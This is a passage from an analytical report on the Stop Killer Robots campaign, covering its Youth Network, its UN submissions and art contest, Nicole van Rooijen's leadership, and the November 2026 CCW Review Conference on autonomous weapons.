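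The Youth Network grew slowly at first. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) gives a membership of 67, an increase of more than 123%, so the network had only about 30 members nearly three years after its launch. By March 2025 it had 154 members in 50 countries, according to the *Annual Report 2024* (2025). At the end of 2025 it had 210 in 53 countries, an average of about four per country. Stop Killer Robots describes the 2025 total as a rise of more than 55% since 2024.

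The Youth Network's members are students, volunteers and young professionals under 30 who do not belong to any of the coalition's member organisations. The total therefore leaves out young people who work or volunteer for those organisations. Applicants fill in an online form, Stop Killer Robots' *Join the Youth Network!*, saying who they are and what they would like to do.

Much of the members' work is writing. In 2025 they wrote 14 blog posts for UN Disarmament Week and International Youth Day, and presented a poster at the UN disarmament research institute's conference on AI and security. Young campaigners also attend diplomatic meetings. In April 2024 the campaign, SGI and Mines Action Canada sponsored ten youth delegates from nine countries to attend Austria's intergovernmental conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna.

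The campaign also encourages students to find out whether their universities are helping to develop such weapons. It cites the Korean university KAIST, which announced a joint project on military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems in 2018. Professors and students around the world responded with a boycott, and KAIST publicly promised not to develop killer robots. The boycott took place before the network existed, but it shows that students can influence a university in a way they can't influence a foreign ministry.

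### The network's submissions to the UN

In 2024 the UN Secretary-General asked for views on autonomous weapons for a report to the General Assembly. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network responded with its *Joint Youth Submission on autonomous weapons systems*, for which members interviewed young people "from around the world". The submission quotes nine people aged 16 to 28, from countries including Pakistan, Ghana, Belgium, Lebanon and Brazil. The network did not state how many people it interviewed or how it chose them.

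The nine raise different concerns. Juline, a 16-year-old from Belgium, says that a person who makes a mistake faces consequences, but for a killer robot "nothing will happen". Hevelyn, 24, from Brazil, wants to live without the fear of "being turned into numbers and data". Deborah, 28, from Sweden, says a treaty would restore her trust in the international system.

None of the nine people quoted speaks in favour of the weapons or sounds undecided. In the last Ipsos survey, 54% of under-35s were opposed. If the network had picked nine people at random from a population with that level of opposition, the chance that all nine would be opponents is about 1 in 250. Some of them were probably campaigners already, since five of the nine first names also appear among the submission's 50 individual signatories, and one of these signatories, Hevelyn Ghizzi, later co-wrote a statement for the network.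 The quotations are useful as examples of what worries young opponents, but they are not a survey of young people.

The submission calls for a treaty with a total ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, the same ban the coalition wants. It argues that young people suffer disproportionately in wars and that autonomous weapons would make wars more likely and spread to armed groups. It also notes that the ban on landmines came only after armies had used them extensively. Some of its evidence is about AI systems that Israel has allegedly used to identify targets in Gaza. Such software is not an autonomous weapon if people approve the targets it suggests, although their approval may be too hasty to count as meaningful human control.

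In 2025 the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network sent the Secretary-General a second submission, on military AI in general. It relies on published research and contains no interviews. The network repeats its demand for a total ban on anti-personnel systems and also calls for a ban on targeting by facial recognition, which it considers unreliable, especially for people who are not white men. It also wants a binding agreement on military AI, with limits on autonomy, independent inspectors, regular audits and penalties for violations. Inspectors would need to see software that armed forces keep secret, and the submission does not explain why governments would let them.

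Its reasoning is more technical than the film's. People who label training data may make mistakes or introduce bias. A system trained on one war may fail in another with different conditions. When it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, its operators may be unable to find out why, and so cannot correct the fault. These problems are good reasons for caution about current systems, but better data and testing could reduce all of them.

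The network accepts that AI could "theoretically" make military operations more precise. It replies, in an argument close to the film's, that doubt, proportionality and the balance between humanity and military necessity are human judgements that an algorithm cannot capture. This is a stronger basis for a permanent ban than the problems with data, but the network asserts it in a few lines of its submission and does not defend it.

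In June 2026 the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network addressed governments in Geneva in a statement on military AI. The statement had seven co-authors, three of whom had signed the 2024 submission. The network again conceded that AI might bring operational advantages. It warned that a human supervisor may have no real control, because people tend to trust a machine's recommendation and have little time to check it. It called for transparency, testing and legal limits on military AI, and for negotiations on a treaty with the same two prohibitions that the coalition wants.

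The statement demands that no system select or engage targets without "meaningful human involvement", but does not define the phrase. If it means that a person must approve each target, the demand would also prohibit the ship defences that the coalition's treaty would allow.

### The "Future 2045" art contest

On 21 September 2024, the International Day of Peace, Stop Killer Robots opened its *Youth Art Contest* to artists under 30, whether or not they belonged to the network. It invited them to imagine life in 2045 with or without a treaty on autonomous weapons. They could submit pictures, songs, spoken word, poems or short stories in any of the six UN languages. The rules excluded work made with AI, partly because access to AI tools is unequal. The campaign planned to give six winners 200 dollars each and scheduled an online event for 28 May 2025 to present five winning works.

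The winners included "Fading", a picture by 19-year-old Giulianna Mangiamarchi, and a song by Paul Connor. In *Thinkers*, Connor (2025) describes machines that go to war with "no conscience to face" and no family to call when the killing is over. He makes Chengeta's point about moral understanding more memorably than a submission to the UN would.

The contest can spread the campaign's message, but the entries are not evidence of what young people think, because entrants had to show either the effects of a treaty or how the lack of one would increase "automated harm". Someone who believed that autonomous weapons would save lives could not have entered a picture of 2045 as they expected it to be.

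### Whom the network speaks for

The network often speaks for young people in general. The 2024 submission uses the phrase "we, as youth", and the 2026 statement says that "young people are asking for more than promises". But nobody elected the network's members to speak for their generation. The 200 members, in 53 countries, have varied experience of the subject, but they chose to join a campaign against autonomous weapons and so already agreed on the central question.

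A better reason to listen to them is that young people will live longest with the results of a decision in which they have little say. That would be true even if most people their age disagreed with the network. But it doesn't establish which decision governments should make. Young people also do much of the fighting in wars, and some might prefer to have machines fight in their place.

The network could learn more about its own generation by putting the 2024 interview questions to people who have no connection to the campaign. It would need to publish how it found them, how many it interviewed and what the supporters of autonomous weapons said.

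## How the campaign has used these tools under Nicole van Rooijen

Nicole van Rooijen became executive director in January 2025, nearly four years after the campaign published its last global poll and more than two years after it released *Immoral Code*. Under her, the campaign has aimed much of its publicity at diplomats and politicians and has made little visible use of the polls. Its main test came in November 2026, when the CCW's Review Conference agreed to two more years of work on autonomous weapons but did not commit to a binding treaty.

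### Van Rooijen's career and public statements

Van Rooijen worked at the ICRC for more than 15 years, protecting civilians in armed conflicts. ICCR's short biography, *Nicole van Rooijen*, lists postings in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Introducing our new Executive Director*, she was then Head of Protection for the Asia Pacific region. Her background is in fieldwork and high-level negotiation rather than public campaigning.

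Van Rooijen's case against autonomous weapons is mainly moral. In *Real Stories*, a profile on the Stop Killer Robots website, she says they "cross such a fundamental ethical line" and that letting machines make life-or-death decisions would be "the end of our humanity". A 2025 CIVICUS interview, *‘Enabling machines to make life and death decisions is morally unjustifiable’*, takes its title from a similar remark.

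In her message in the 2025 annual report, van Rooijen adds the practical argument that without specific rules, states and companies can develop and deploy autonomous weapons and other military AI almost unchecked, and that civilians are already suffering as a result. The claim about civilian suffering is harder to establish for autonomous weapons than for military AI in general. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets independently had been used only in select cases.

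Van Rooijen's most formal appearance was a speech at the UN in New York on 12 May 2025. *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG's report* (Van Rooijen, 2025) summarises 29 submissions from regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, so most of the speech relays other people's views. In her closing appeal, she said the Secretary-General had "rightly" called for a treaty by 2026. She also told UN News (2025) that governments were beginning to agree on a few key issues, which she called a "huge improvement".

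The polls do not appear in the speech, the profile or the annual report, including her message there. This may be partly because the surveys are old. The campaign's last one predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made drones a daily news story.

### A wider mandate

The coalition has extended its mandate beyond autonomous weapons to include AI-enabled targeting, military decision-support software and, more broadly, "the automation of harm by armed actors". Its main aim is still a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Van Rooijen presents the extra work as a way to put outside pressure on the treaty talks.

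She calls one new area of work the "pipeline of harm". The term describes a long process that starts when someone collects personal data without informed consent and ends with an autonomous weapon. For example, an app might record a person's movements, a government might obtain the records to monitor protesters, and an army might later feed the same records into software that suggests targets. The campaign wants people who work on civilian AI and people who work on military AI to see the connection, though it does not aim to be the expert on every stage.

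This could make the subject less remote, since far more people have worried about their data than about a weapon they have never seen. But the campaign's evidence of public support doesn't cover this message. The Ipsos surveys asked only about autonomous weapons, not about software that advises a human commander. The nine-country study by Jungherr and his co-authors suggests that people are more willing to accept lethal systems when a human stays in control. According to the research that Rosert and Sauer summarise, a campaign message should also be simple and concrete, and the process that leads from phone data to air strikes is neither simple nor concrete.

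### The New York screening and consultations

In May 2025 the campaign showed *Immoral Code* in New York to campaigners and diplomats, shortly before governments met at UN headquarters for two days of informal consultations. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots appeared at the screening.

According to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*, 96 states took part in the consultations, which covered ethics, human rights and other matters that the Geneva talks had neglected. The screening was well timed, because a film about people struggling with moral dilemmas suits that agenda better than it would suit a drafting session. However, the campaign did not report how many diplomats came or which countries they represented. Diplomats also have to follow instructions from their capitals, so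 the screening could at most have given some of them an argument to send home.

The campaign also sponsored 19 campaigners from 16 countries to attend the consultations. In its statement on ethics, Stop Killer Robots said that people of all backgrounds had told its campaigners they feared these weapons, and that members of the public had expressed concern "time and time again" on social media. The statement listed Nobel laureates, faith leaders, technology workers, young people, veterans and members of parliament who supported a treaty, and called the dictates of the public conscience "clear".

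The polls would have supported that last claim better, because Ipsos questioned people who had not sought out the subject, whereas people who write to campaigners or post about killer robots have chosen to do so. Despite their faults, the polls are the campaign's best evidence of what the wider public thinks. Stop Killer Robots' October 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee Statement* (2025), also left out the polls and relied on experts, Nobel laureates, faith leaders and civil society.

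Young people's contributions also had little visible effect in New York. Governments were there to discuss a report by the Secretary-General, for which the Youth Network had written a submission in 2024. In her summary of the outside submissions, Van Rooijen named the ICRC and Amnesty International but did not mention young people. The network's 2025 submission went to a separate UN report.

After the consultations, the campaign asked for a second meeting in New York and for a resolution that set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. The General Assembly's resolution that December was much vaguer, referring only to "future negotiations".

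### The petition, the pledge and LinkedIn

Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International started a petition calling on government leaders to launch negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the campaign reported on its home page that the petition had more than 20,000 signatures. According to Digital Watch, the signatories come from over 102 countries, an average of roughly 200 per country. Few governments would notice so small a number. The petition shows that the campaign has supporters in many places, but the polls are far better evidence of how common opposition to these weapons is.

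In October 2026 the campaigning group WeMove Europe opened a separate petition to European leaders, who it said "won't move unless they feel the public behind them". It promised to take the petition to the Review Conference if it reached 100,000 signatures, about five times the total on the older petition.

Any serving member of a national, regional or international parliament can sign the parliamentary pledge to support new international law on autonomous weapons. More than 150 had signed by June 2026, including 41 in 2025. A signature commits only the signer, but members of parliament can put questions to ministers, which most people who sign petitions cannot do.

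The pledge also provides the campaign's clearest example of public work leading to a political result. TEDIC, a member organisation in Paraguay, turned its Asunción office into an exhibition on AI and automated violence, with documentaries, podcasts and debates. More than 200 people came. Stop Killer Robots credits this and related events with winning another signature from a Paraguayan politician. The result is modest, and the campaign does not say how the exhibition persuaded the signatory. Other members approached politicians directly. Spanish campaigners met the defence minister, Margarita Robles, and a Colombian group helped run a four-hour seminar for members of Congress and their staff.

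In 2025, the campaign focused its social media work mainly on LinkedIn, after many diplomats and disarmament specialists moved there from Twitter/X. Its LinkedIn following grew by 63% and engagement there by 120%, compared with average increases of 13.9% and 23.7% across all its channels. It did not publish the number of followers. Late in the year it also started a Substack newsletter for people new to the subject, with a built-in way to donate.

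LinkedIn is a sensible choice for a small organisation whose immediate problem is a diplomatic conference, since it helps the campaign reach diplomats and others who already work on the issue. But Wareham's idea of a movement that forces governments to negotiate depends on pressure from the wider public.

### Support before the Review Conference

Governments expressed support in several ways before and during the conference, and the totals measure different things.

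| Date | What states did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Voted for a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee | 156 |
| December 2025 | Voted for the same resolution in the full Assembly | 164 |
| September 2026 | Accepted the Geneva draft as a basis for negotiations | Over 70 |
| October 2026 | Supported a new UN resolution | 163 |
| November 2026 | Supported a binding instrument, midway through the Review Conference | 98 |

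Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records 5 votes against and 8 abstentions in the committee, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records 6 votes against and 7 abstentions in the full Assembly. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour the following October. Support for these resolutions was already close to its maximum, so a year of campaigning could not have raised it much.

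The Netherlands, which chaired the Geneva talks, began revising a "rolling text" of elements for a possible agreement in 2024. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, and four more joined them in November. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number had passed 70 by 4 September 2026. The next day, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners, the Secretary-General and the ICRC had all pressed governments to act that year, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase the campaign caused.

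The count of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign had counted 130 in August, but that figure must have included countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 members, so the lower count doesn't mean that governments changed their minds. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also puts support at around 100 nations. If all 98 were members, they made up 77% of the convention, enough to win under the two-thirds rule of the landmine and cluster munition processes.

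### What happened in Geneva

Before the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed binding rules in a video message to the conference, and the ICRC and Pope Leo XIV had already called for them. The Vatican was already raising the issue when the campaign wrote to the Pope in 2025 to encourage him to continue.

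Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026) in an interview for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates got around the Russian veto by talking informally all week, and the conference never formally adopted its agenda.

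The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, a month after the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

The totals also include states whose support for a treaty was less firm than it appeared. NPR listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, and both had joined the declaration of readiness in September 2025. But in Geneva, France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Some German members of parliament had signed the campaign's pledge that year.

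In the final hours, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November.

Under the deal, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Rauf said Russia had also insisted on removing a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so the result could be a treaty or optional guidelines.

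### Two verdicts on the outcome

AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots calling the outcome "a watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a binding instrument. Van Rooijen said delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

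Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the same decision a "significant achievement", though she accepted that people could view it positively or negatively.

Earlier mandates give her view some support. In 2021 the CCW told its experts to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 it told them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The 2026 decision is the first of the three to call for an instrument itself. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate. The campaign's treaty would make the same division.

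But the campaign is right about its main concern. The new mandate keeps the consensus rule and leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, so Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028, as either could have in 2026. Two years of drafting may produce a more detailed agreement that is no more likely to be binding.

### Whether any government cited public opinion

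No report by ABC News, AFP, NPR, Deen or Stanciuc quotes a government giving public opinion as a reason for its position. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued instead that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". However, delegates did most of their work informally, and some may have mentioned their voters in speeches that no journalist reported.

Public opinion also does not easily explain the positions governments took. Turkey had one of the largest majorities against autonomous weapons in the campaign's last Ipsos survey, yet it was among the states that resisted binding rules. Smaller majorities in the United States, Russia and Israel also opposed the weapons. Their governments may have concluded that few people would hold their position against them.

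Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria already wanted binding rules, but they gave way in the last hours because the consensus rule left them a choice between a weak mandate and none. Their retreat suggests a different obstacle from the lack of courage implied by WeMove Europe, which had told potential signatories that governments "find the courage to act" when thousands of people speak together.
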